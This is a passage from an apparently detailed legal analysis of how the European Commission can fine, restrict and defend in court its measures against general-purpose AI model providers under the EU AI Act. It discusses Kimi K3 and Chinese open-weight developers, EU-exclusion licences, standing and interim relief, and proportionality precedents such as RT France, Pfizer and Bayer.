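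The article also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which grows until a company complies, but does not empower the Commission to impose one on a model provider. A provider that keeps refusing information therefore probably risks a second fine rather than a daily charge like those the AI Office can impose over AI systems.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

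| Provider | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large platform company | €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |
| Mid-sized laboratory | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| Developer that gives weights away | €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |

The figures in the first row are close to Alphabet's, for which Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. The other two companies are invented. A fine could take about eleven days' turnover from the platform company or the laboratory, and about nine months' turnover from the small developer.

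Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* notes. That rule would limit the fine for the small developer in the table to €600,000. Article 101 has no such rule, so the developer has to rely on the Commission, and if necessary the courts, to find a fine near €15 million disproportionate.

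A company that gives a model away can still face a very high maximum fine, because the percentage applies to all its turnover and not just what the model earns. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* interprets this as the turnover of the whole group. On that reading, revenue from Alibaba's online shops would count towards the maximum fine for its Qwen models, and revenue from Xiaomi's phones would count towards the maximum for its models.

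The wording leaves some doubt about whose turnover counts, though. Article 99, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a competition-law term that can cover a whole group, while Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers". A subsidiary that published a model under its own name could argue that only its own turnover counts. The Commission would probably resist this, since any group could otherwise reduce its maximum fine to €15 million by having a company with no revenue publish the weights.

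The figures are maximums, and the Commission may be slow to impose fines. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission can fine large platforms up to 6% of turnover. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after those rules took effect in 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

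### Collecting from a provider with no EU office

Most foreign providers must appoint an authorised representative, which gives the Commission a contact in the EU. According to Mätzler, the August requests show that the AI Office expects these providers to have appointed one by now. However, Article 101 allows fines only on providers, so the Commission could not collect a fine from the representative. It could fine a provider for failing to appoint one, but it would have to collect that fine from the provider too.

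A fine is easier to collect from a provider that has assets or income in the EU. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission decision that imposes a fine is enforceable in the member states through their ordinary civil procedure. Enforcement can target the provider's bank accounts and offices there, as well as money that European customers owe it. The treaty does not bind courts in Beijing or California, and courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties.

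The Commission can also threaten a company's access to the EU market, which works on developers that want to keep selling there. It cannot use Article 93 to make internet companies block the provider's API or the repositories that hold its weights. The Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, carried by KIRO 7, reports that Brussels can "cut off" companies that break the Act, which is somewhat too strong for models.

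The Commission could fine a developer that has no representative, customers or assets in the EU and only uploads weights to a public repository, if it could show that the upload was part of a commercial activity. The developer could ignore the decision and still upload its next model. The debt would become a problem if the developer opened an office or started selling in Europe before the limitation period ran out. Investors might also object to an unpaid fine, and cautious European companies might avoid the model.

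A large American developer such as Meta, by contrast, earns too much in Europe to ignore a fine, even if a particular model makes no money. The obstacle to fining it is more likely to be political, since the Associated Press notes that earlier EU fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump.

### Kimi K3 and a licence that brings in money

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how a developer's business model affects the Commission's reach. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that developers ranked Kimi K3 above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard.

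K3 very probably exceeds the threshold for presumed systemic risk. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. At six operations per active parameter per token, it would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on roughly the same number of tokens two years earlier.

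Moonshot released the weights six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, but too late to qualify for the 2027 deadline that applies to older models.

Anyone can download K3, but companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to the model as a service, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Companies that only build K3 into a feature of their own product do not need one. Graham and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that limit.

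This restriction probably disqualifies K3 from the open-source exemptions, for the same reason as Mistral Large 4, so Moonshot would need an EU representative even if K3 posed no systemic risk.

Revenue from the Union can also help the Commission enforce a fine. Graham and Xu wrote that "with revenue comes regulability", though they were discussing a possible American ban. If a European cloud company owed Moonshot a share of its revenue, a national court might be able to seize those payments to cover a fine.

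The agreements could also help with a withdrawal. The Commission could ask Moonshot to stop licensing K3 to hosts in the EU and to end existing agreements where their terms allow. This would be much more effective than making the same request of a developer that released its model under the MIT licence, because that developer would have no agreements to end.

### The other Chinese developers

The Commission's leverage over the other main Chinese developers varies.

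| Developer | Open-weight models | What it could lose in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Payments from companies that host K3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Cloud business, including its work with Siemens |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Sales of phones and other devices |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | Any API customers |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | Any API customers |

Alibaba and Xiaomi have the most to lose from enforcement. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen into its software for managing products. DeepSeek and Z.ai have less to lose because they mainly make models, and users who download the weights pay them nothing.

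The Commission would also find it harder to calculate the maximum fine for some of these companies. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* gives stock codes for Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi, which publish accounts because they are listed. It gives none for Moonshot or DeepSeek, so the Commission might have to ask them for their turnover.

Pushing these models out of the EU would hurt European companies. Huxiu reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model. It adds that the American export controls of June 2026, which briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide, made European companies more wary of depending on American suppliers. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own hardware would not lose access to its model this way.

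Some of the advice these developers receive is inaccurate. Huxiu says the full systemic-risk duties apply to Chinese frontier models with at least 70 billion parameters, but the Act has no such threshold. A model that used 70 billion parameters for each token would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations.

### The August requests and Chinese recipients

In October 2026, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had sent requests for information to companies in China as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. She said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. This suggests that Euractiv's figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests alone actually covers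 both sets.

The Commission does not appear to have named a Chinese recipient, so outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot or DeepSeek had to answer questions about safety or only about copyright. None of the five developers appears to have announced that it has appointed an EU representative or notified the Commission. The Act does not require such announcements, so they may have done both privately.

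If the replies that ECO reported in November came from every company that was sent written questions, the Chinese companies answered too, which would be a good sign for the Commission. But answering written questions demands little of a company. The Commission would learn more about its influence by asking for something companies are more reluctant to provide, such as access to an internal version of a model with its refusals removed.

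Huxiu warns that Chinese developers who commit to European rules could also run into Chinese restrictions on sending frontier weights abroad. The warning was about a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which no Chinese model developer had signed by early August, but a demand for unpublished weights would raise the problem more directly.

According to The Standard, China's internet regulator has also sent officials to question staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot over allegations that the companies passed users' data to Anthropic's Claude. Companies under such scrutiny will probably hesitate before giving internal records to a foreign authority.

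### Leaving the EU out

A developer that doesn't want to comply can try to exclude the EU. Meta partly did so in 2024 with the Llama 3.2 models that process images. Their licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, but let Europeans use products that others had built on the models. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, another open-weight model from 2024, does not apply in the EU.

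Under the Commission's guidelines, clearly excluding a model from the EU market protects its developer, but the model may still fall under the Act. Freshfields explains that a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU then becomes the model's provider.

Tencent's wording has a good chance of meeting that test. Meta's is more doubtful, because a licence that allows Europeans to use the model inside other products hardly rules out use in the EU. If a developer excluded the EU in its licence but advertised the model to European businesses or sold them API access, the Commission could reasonably treat the exclusion as a pretence. The terms reported for Kimi K3 restrict hosting and branding, not where people may use the model.

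Delaying a European launch works well for a hosted model, because the developer can refuse connections from the EU until it is ready to comply, but it works badly for downloadable weights. If a developer publishes weights elsewhere in March and plans a European release in September, people in the EU will probably have copies in March. The developer would need to clearly exclude the EU for those six months, and a public promise to launch there later might weaken that exclusion.

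The rule on exclusions can produce odd results. If a start-up in Tallinn with €2 million in turnover built a product on an excluded model with systemic risk, the guidelines would treat it as the model's provider. It would have to notify the Commission, test the model and document how another company trained it, and it could be fined up to €15 million, more than seven times its turnover. It would also be breaking the licence, so a careful start-up would choose another model.

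The rule at least gives the Commission a company in the EU that it can question and fine. But people do not become providers under the rule by merely downloading the weights for their own use, and it is unclear whether someone who copies the weights to a European website without building a system becomes one.

A court might reject the rule. Under the Act's definition, a provider must have developed the model or had it developed. The start-up in Tallinn did neither, and the guidelines cannot extend the definition. If a court rejected the rule and the exclusion still protected the developer, the model would have no provider. The authorities would then have to rely on the rules for AI systems to deal with the start-up's product.

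## How a developer can challenge a decision in court

A developer that objects to a fine, a withdrawal request or a ban on releasing its model can sue the European Commission in the EU courts in Luxembourg. The developer can be based anywhere, but a lawyer qualified in the European Economic Area must represent it. The courts examine fines thoroughly, but they are unlikely to lift a release ban quickly enough to help the developer. The Commission's power to order such a ban is legally doubtful.

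As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have challenged the Commission's powers over models in court. The best guides are therefore judgments under competition law and the EU's other digital laws.

### The right to be heard

Most of a provider's procedural rights come from another law. Article 94 of the AI Act, which Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) reproduces, gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, with the necessary adaptations. Under that article of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), an authority must:

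- give the exact grounds for its measure;
- inform the company of the measure without delay, and of the remedies and their deadlines;
- hear the company beforehand, allowing it at least 10 working days.

Article 18 was written for national authorities, so it refers to remedies under national law. National courts cannot annul Commission decisions, so the Commission would have to direct a model provider to the EU courts instead.

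In urgent cases an authority may act before hearing the company, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This partly answers CCIA Europe's complaint that Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which covers the power to order interim measures, includes no right to be heard. The right comes from the Act, and an implementing regulation cannot remove it. But the Commission can order interim measures only in urgent cases, so it will often be able to act before hearing the company.

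The exception applies only when a hearing is impossible. Suppose officials learn on 1 March that a model due for release on 12 April is dangerous. They have time for a two-week hearing, so a ban issued on 11 April without one would be vulnerable in court, though the developer would normally also have to show that a hearing might have changed the outcome. If the developer had announced the release only the day before, the Commission could defend the ban much more easily.

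### Additional rights before a fine

Before it fines a provider, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission limits the reply to 50 pages plus annexes, and may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. Three weeks is short for a provider that disputes the results of a model evaluation, because repeating the tests over the Code's usual 20 business days would take four weeks.

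The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets redacted. The Commission normally shows the unredacted file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share the contents with the provider. The provider cannot see the internal documents of the AI Office, the AI Board or the Scientific Panel, so if the panel's alert started the case, the provider might never learn how the panel reached its view.

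The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If a breach continues, the period begins when the breach ends. Each request for information or access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

Suppose a developer publishes a model without adequate safeguards in April 2027 and deletes it in May. If the breach ends in May, the Commission has five years to fine the developer, until May 2032. A request for information in March 2030 would move the deadline to March 2035, and later requests could move it to May 2037 at most. But if the breach lasts as long as other people circulate copies, the five years might not begin for a long time.

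Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Steps to enforce payment restart this period, so a foreign developer may still have to pay after five years.

### Three ways to use the courts

A developer's main way to challenge a decision is an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The General Court can annul the decision if the Commission had no power to adopt it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The developer must sue within two months of receiving the decision. The court's rules add ten days to this deadline for distance. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

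The court can change a fine as well as annul the decision imposing it. Article 101(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, gives the court "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This matters most to small developers facing the €15 million maximum, because the court could find a breach and still reduce the fine to, for example, €200,000.

The third route is to ask the court to suspend the decision. Unless the court grants this, a developer must comply with a withdrawal request while its case continues. Articles 278 and 279 of the Treaty allow the court to suspend a decision or order other temporary measures, but only if the developer has also brought a main action.

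### Who can sue

Anyone can challenge a decision that the Commission addresses to them, so a provider can sue over a fine, a designation or a ban on its own model. Others must normally show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. The Court of Justice has interpreted "individually" strictly since the 1960s, and belonging to a group of affected businesses that others can join is not enough.

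A court challenge by a start-up that builds on a withdrawn model would therefore probably fail, because any other company could have built on the same model. A cloud company would have a better chance if the Commission had asked Moonshot to end that company's agreement to host Kimi K3. People who already have the weights would struggle to show that a withdrawal request affects their legal position, because it does not require them to delete their copies.

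Companies can sometimes challenge a decision addressed to someone else. In February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp’s appeal*, the Court of Justice annulled an order that had declared WhatsApp's case against the European Data Protection Board inadmissible. The Board had addressed its decision to national authorities, but the decision settled parts of a case against WhatsApp. The judgment may help a developer whose case depends on a decision addressed to someone else, but probably not the thousands of people who use its model.

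Those people have some indirect routes to court. They can ask to intervene in support of the provider if they have an interest in the result. If a platform deletes a user's copy because of a withdrawal request and the user sues the platform, the national court can ask the Court of Justice whether the request was valid. Member states do not have to show an interest of their own, so France could challenge a measure against Mistral even if Mistral accepted it.

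### Which acts a developer can challenge

*International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981), a European Court of Justice judgment, established that a company can challenge acts with binding legal effects but not preparatory steps. IBM had tried to stop a competition case by challenging the Commission's decision to open it and its statement of objections. Both were preparatory steps, so IBM had to wait for a final decision. Under the full test in a later judgment, T-241/97 (reproduced on BAILII), an act can be challenged, whatever its form, if it has binding effects that bring about "a distinct change in his legal position".

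Applied to the AI Act, the test gives roughly these results:

| Act | Can the developer challenge it separately? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert from the Scientific Panel | No | The AI Office can close it |
| Structured dialogue | No | The developer does not have to agree to anything |
| Preliminary findings | No | They prepare a decision on a fine |
| Designation as a model with systemic risk | Yes | It imposes new duties |
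| Request for information | Depends on whether it is binding | Some letters may be only a first step |
| Request for access to a model | Yes | The Commission must adopt a decision |
| Request to mitigate, restrict or withdraw | Probably | The Commission can fine a refusal |
| Interim measure | Yes | It can prohibit a release immediately |
| Fine | Yes | The developer must pay |

Structured dialogues leave a gap in judicial control. If officials told a developer that they would prefer it not to publish its weights, and the developer kept them private to avoid trouble, it would have no decision to challenge. In Case T-95/99 (reproduced on vLex), the court refused to review a provisional position on which the Commission was still willing to hear comments. A developer that wants a ruling would have to wait for a formal measure, or publish the weights and risk prompting one.

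A designation by the European Commission is easier to challenge because the extra duties begin when the developer learns of it. The same should apply when the Commission rejects a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk. Developers may have good grounds to dispute a designation because the Commission can base it on broad criteria.

If the Commission refuses to show a developer part of the file, the developer normally has to wait and raise the refusal when it challenges the fine. In a case brought by cement companies, the Court of First Instance (1992) treated such a refusal as a preparatory step. A decision to show a company's secrets to someone else is different because the disclosure cannot be undone. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must notify the company of such a decision and wait at least a week before disclosing the secrets, which gives the company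 a short time to ask a judge to suspend the decision.

### Is a "request" binding?

Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" that a provider mitigate a risk or withdraw its model. The provider can challenge the request in court immediately if it is binding. If it is only an invitation, the provider must wait for a fine before it can sue.

There are two main arguments that a request is only an invitation. First, Article 93 uses "by decision" for making commitments binding, but not for requesting measures. Second, the legislators used stronger language for AI systems. Under Article 75c, which the Digital Omnibus added, the AI Office adopts a decision that a company has broken the rules and can "order" it to comply. The legislators could have used the same word for models when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they did not.

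The arguments that a request is binding are stronger. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to comply with a request, even if the provider has broken no other rule. A request therefore obliges the provider to do something it was previously free not to do, which is the sort of change the IBM test requires. Recital 164 describes requests as a way of enforcing providers' obligations. Article 92 also uses "request" for access to a model, and the Commission's own implementing regulation requires a decision for such access. It would be strange if a provider could challenge a request to let officials test its model but not a request to withdraw it.

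Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* adds that the Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act. This does not establish which requests count as decisions, but the same recital mentions fines for failing to comply with requested measures.

A cautious provider would sue within two months. If the request is binding and the provider misses that deadline, it probably cannot challenge a later fine by arguing that the request was unlawful. If it sues and the court finds that the request is not binding, the provider loses only its legal costs and has a judgment that the request imposed no obligation.

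For information about AI systems, the legislators avoided this problem by separating simple requests from formal decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the AI Office must mention the company's right to go to court when it requests information by decision. Article 91 does not separate the two, and in the European Commission's text, providers "shall supply the information requested". This suggests that every request under Article 91 is binding. But the Commission called its first letters of August 2026 "simple" requests, and a court might take this to mean that they were not binding.

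### How closely judges check technical evidence

The leading case on complex evidence is *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P). The Commission had prohibited a merger between Tetra Laval, which makes drinks cartons, and Sidel, which makes machines for producing plastic bottles. It expected the merged company to use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for these machines. The lower court annulled the prohibition in 2002, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2005.

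The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic assessments. But judges must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and supports the conclusions. The quality of the evidence was particularly important in this case because the Commission was predicting harm that depended on a long chain of events.

Decisions about open weights also tend to rest on predictions. The Commission might argue that someone will download a model, fine-tune away its refusals and use it to attack a hospital. If officials had fine-tuned the model and it completed 34 of 100 simulated break-ins, a judge would be more likely to examine how they gathered and weighed the evidence than to decide whether 34 was too many. The judge might ask whether they tested the version the developer published, whether they could repeat the result,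 and whether they ignored tests that contradicted it.

Published weights make the Commission's test results easier to check in court. The developer can repeat the tests on the same files, and the court can appoint an expert to do so without needing access from either side. For an unpublished model, the expert would need the developer's cooperation, and the developer might reasonably fear a leak.

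### Challenging a request for information

Courts give the Commission much more freedom at the start of an investigation. In a competition case, the Commission required Meta to hand over internal documents containing particular search terms. Meta argued that this would capture many irrelevant and private documents. The General Court dismissed Meta's action in May 2023 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20*, 2023). It held that Meta had not shown that the request went beyond what was necessary, or that a virtual data room with restricted access to sensitive documents gave personal data too little protection.

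According to Alessi's (2026) slides on the case, the test is whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it sent the request, that the information might help it determine whether an infringement had taken place. The Commission would easily satisfy this if it asked an open-weight developer for its training compute or test results. Its task may be even easier under Article 91, which requires only that the information be necessary to assess compliance.

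A developer would have a better chance against a very broad request, such as one for every internal message that mentions "jailbreak", but it would probably have to explain which parts went too far. In T-451/20, the General Court considered an overall assessment of necessity inappropriate, and Meta challenged this approach in its appeal, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) issued a press release on that appeal and a parallel one, so the General Court's judgment may not be the final ruling on the test.

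### Asking for a ban to be lifted quickly

Judgments usually come too late to save a planned release. The General Court took almost three years to decide Meta's case. It was faster with ByteDance's challenge to its designation under the Digital Markets Act, but even the eight months or so that took is a long time for an AI model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 came out only three months apart. A developer whose release the Commission has stopped would therefore also need to ask the court to suspend the decision.

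To have the decision suspended until the court rules, the developer must show that it has a serious legal argument and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The judge also weighs the developer's interests against the public interest in keeping the decision in force.

ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, failed to meet the condition on harm (T-1077/23 R). It argued that the designation would force it to disclose strategic information about how TikTok profiles its users. In February 2024 the President of the General Court refused to suspend the designation because ByteDance had not shown a real risk of such disclosure or of serious and irreparable harm. The General Court dismissed ByteDance's main action that July, and ByteDance appealed.

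A developer of an open-weight model would also struggle to show irreparable harm. Judges rarely regard lost revenue as irreparable unless it threatens a company's survival, because the company can claim compensation later. The developer could argue that it will permanently lose programmers to a rival's model. That harm is harder to compensate than lost revenue, but the developer would also have more difficulty proving it.

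The balance of interests would probably be an even greater obstacle. If a judge suspended a ban on publishing weights, the developer could upload them the same day, and the Commission could not recall the copies even if it won the case a year later. Judges try to avoid temporary orders that make the final judgment pointless, so they would have a strong reason to leave the ban in place. A developer that wanted to keep a hosted model running would have a better argument, because it could switch the model off if it lost.

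A judge could also choose a compromise, such as allowing the developer to sell access through an API while keeping the weights private. The same court reached a similar compromise for Facebook in October 2020, when it suspended part of the Commission's request for documents until the parties could handle sensitive personal data in a virtual data room.

### Is the power to block a release valid?

An implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the AI Act does not. If the Commission blocked a release under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the developer could ask the court to annul the order and, under Article 277 of the Treaty, argue that Article 5(3) is itself invalid. The developer could make this argument even though the two-month deadline for challenging the regulation directly ran out in mid-October 2026.

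The main test for implementing acts comes from *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13), a 2014 case about the EU's job-search network. The Commission may use an implementing act to add detail to a law if the detail follows the law's general aims and is necessary or appropriate for carrying out the law. It may not supplement or amend the law, even on minor points. The Commission won that case, so it has some discretion under the test.

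The Commission's best argument is that Article 5(3) only adds detail to a power it already has under Article 93. That article allows it to ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and an interim measure lets it do so before harm occurs. The Commission could also cite *Camera Care* (792/79 R), a 1980 competition case. The law at the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because it might otherwise be unable to use its main powers effectively. This argument is quite strong for open weights because a decision made after the upload cannot undo it.

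But in *Camera Care*, the Court derived the interim power from the Commission's power, under the competition law of the time, to require companies by decision to end an infringement. The AI Act lacks such a power, since Article 93 allows the Commission only to "request". In *Ford* (228/82 and 229/82), the Court added in 1984 that an interim measure may not go beyond what the final decision could order. Article 5(3) applies before proceedings that can end only in a fine, and a decision to fine a developer does not block its model. The Commission would have to argue that the relevant final measure is a request under Article 93.

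The wording of the Act also casts doubt on the legal basis for orders under Article 5(3) of the regulation. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. Article 92(6) covers arrangements and conditions "for the evaluations", but an Article 5(3) order requires no evaluation. Article 101(6) covers arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but the Commission can issue the order only before it opens proceedings. A ban on a release is also hard to describe as a safeguard for the company that receives it. None of the regulation's recitals explains the power or mentions interim measures.

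Article 101 does not list ignoring an interim measure as a ground for a fine. A decision under Article 5(3) would still bind the developer, but the Commission could probably fine the developer only for the underlying breach of the Act. The omission from Article 101 suggests that the legislators did not expect the Commission to order interim measures.

The Digital Omnibus also counts against the Commission. The legislators put the AI Office's new powers over AI systems in the Act itself. According to recital 33 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they left the Commission to specify only the rules on limitation periods, access to the file and the disclosure of information. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75d AI Act Safeguards and further specification* limits the Commission's implementing acts on access to the file to "practical arrangements". It would be surprising if the legislators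 had been this careful about systems but had let the Commission create a power to ban models on its own. The Commission could reply that these limits apply only to systems, but they are still evidence of how the legislators understood implementing acts.

A court would probably find that Article 5(3) goes too far, although *Camera Care* makes the outcome uncertain. The court could annul an order made under that paragraph without affecting the rules on evaluations and fines. If the model were already on the market, the Commission could use Article 93 instead and rely on the urgency exception to the right to be heard. If the developer had not yet supplied the model to anyone, the Commission would have no obvious substitute, because Article 93 also applies only to providers.

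## Whether a restriction on open weights would be proportionate

Even if the Commission has a valid power to restrict a model, it must use that power proportionately. No EU court has ruled on a restriction on publishing model weights, so any answer relies on analogy. The closest cases concern a Russian television channel, an antibiotic in animal feed and a group of pesticides. They suggest that a court would probably accept delaying release by some weeks. It would want stronger evidence to justify keeping the weights private for longer, and would rarely accept a ban on every use of a model.

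### The proportionality test

A proportionate measure must have:

- a legitimate aim;
- suitability, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim;
- necessity, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well;
- a fair balance between its benefits and the harm it does.

A developer that challenges a ban by pointing to a milder measure, such as a warning, has to argue that the milder measure would work about as well.

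Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so it applies even to a measure that limits no fundamental right. A measure that does limit a right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights must also have a legal basis and respect that right's "essence", as the General Court of the European Union (2022) explained in *RT France* (T-125/22). An order under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation could therefore fail for lack of a legal basis before judges considered whether it was proportionate.

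Preventing attacks on hospitals or the spread of a new pathogen is plainly a legitimate aim, so the argument will probably mostly concern the other three requirements.

### Expression, science and business

Article 11 of the Charter protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. Article 13 requires scientific research to be free of constraint. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law", so it leaves more room for regulation than the other two.

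A company that earns money from open weights would rely on Article 16. Article 13 matters more to researchers who study how models work internally, because they cannot do that through an API. The Commission could reduce this problem by letting vetted researchers have the weights.

It is less clear whether publishing weights counts as expression. Article 11 of the EU Charter has the same meaning as Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *A2B Connect* (T-307/22), a 2025 case brought by internet providers, the General Court of the European Union noted that Article 10 covers the means of spreading information as well as the information itself. Article 10 also protects people regardless of their role or motive, so a company that publishes weights to attract customers could rely on it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that source code is protected speech because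 programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Publishing weights is more like giving away a machine than publishing source code, because nobody can read weights, as programmers read code, to find out what the developer thinks. If distributing any useful file counted as expression, distributing malware would count too. If the Commission stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights, the developer could still publish papers, test results and its opinions about the model.

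Users may have a stronger freedom of expression claim than the developer. They get information from models and use them to write, so a restriction could limit their freedom to receive and impart information even if the weights are not expression.

A court could avoid deciding whether the right to impart information covers releasing model weights. In *A2B Connect*, the General Court left open whether internet providers have their own right to impart information. It assumed that they might, applied the conditions for limiting that right, and dismissed the case.

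Some of the knowledge in a model deserves protection even though people could misuse it. CDT Europe, a civil society group in Brussels, made this point about the first draft of the Code of Practice, warning that the line between vaccine research and instructions for a biological weapon is not always obvious, and that loosely defined risks could lead developers to suppress legitimate speech. This criticism would apply less to a restriction based on a specific test result than to one based on a model's general knowledge of biology.

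### A broadcasting ban that survived

On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council of the EU banned RT France and other Russian state media from broadcasting in the Union until 31 July. RT France argued that this was censorship, but the General Court upheld the ban.

The court relied partly on the ban being temporary and reversible. The Council could extend it only while Russia continued both its aggression and its propaganda against the EU. RT France could still carry out research and interviews, and broadcast outside the EU. The judges also checked whether the Council had solid evidence about who controlled the channel and what it broadcast.

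The Commission could make an order to keep weights private more like the ban in *RT France* by setting an end date, stating what would end the order sooner, and leaving the developer free to sell access through an API. Article 5(3) sets no time limit, so unless the order sets one, it would look much less like that ban.

The differences mostly favour a developer. The Council has broad discretion in foreign policy, and it was responding to a war by targeting a channel that the Russian state funded. The Commission would be enforcing product rules against an ordinary company. The broadcasting ban also applied to every operator in the Union, including internet providers, and stopped new programmes as they appeared. An order under the AI Act applies only to the provider, and the weights are a finished file that anyone with a copy can pass on.

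The Commission would have a stronger reason to act early than the Council had when it banned RT France. A late ban could still have stopped future broadcasts, but the Commission can't recover copies of a model's weights that people downloaded before it acted.

Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *Case Law, EU*, criticised the judgment as arguably a "deeply-problematic" application of the law on free expression. But the General Court relied on the judgment again when it dismissed the internet providers' action in *A2B Connect*, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU CASE T-307/22 / Judgment* (2025).

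*RT France* also shows that the court can move quickly. It ruled on 27 July 2022, less than five months after the ban began. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022) describes the ruling as the Grand Chamber's first under the expedited procedure, which a developer could also request.

### How much evidence the Commission needs

Nobody can know before a release how much harm people will do with the weights. The precautionary principle lets EU authorities act against a risk before they have established how serious it is. Two cases show how much evidence they still need.

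*Pfizer* (T-13/99) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The Council banned this use in 1998 because it feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the practice. Pfizer, the only producer, sued and lost on every claim, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002).

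According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the court held that authorities do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but they cannot act on "mere conjecture". They need as thorough a scientific assessment as possible from independent, well-qualified experts, and they may reject the experts' conclusions only if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. So if outside evaluators found a model safe to publish, the Commission could still restrict it, but it would need a serious technical answer to their findings.

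The court also gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is "virtually irreversible". Doctors rarely used this family of antibiotics at the time, but the Council was entitled to preserve their effectiveness for future patients. The Commission could similarly argue that it should not have to wait for an attack before acting, because it could not undo the release that made the attack possible.

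In *Bayer CropScience* (C-499/18 P), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld restrictions that the Commission had imposed in 2013 on three pesticides that harm bees. The Commission had to provide "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the pesticides met the safety criteria. It did not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty, complete an exhaustive assessment or wait for studies that were still under way. Scientists agreed that deaths of individual bees increase the risk to a colony, and the Commission could act even though they did not know how many deaths a colony could survive.

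Tests of AI models leave similar uncertainty, since officials may show that a model completes many simulated break-ins but not know how many real attacks would follow. Under the reasoning in *Bayer*, that uncertainty alone would not invalidate a restriction.

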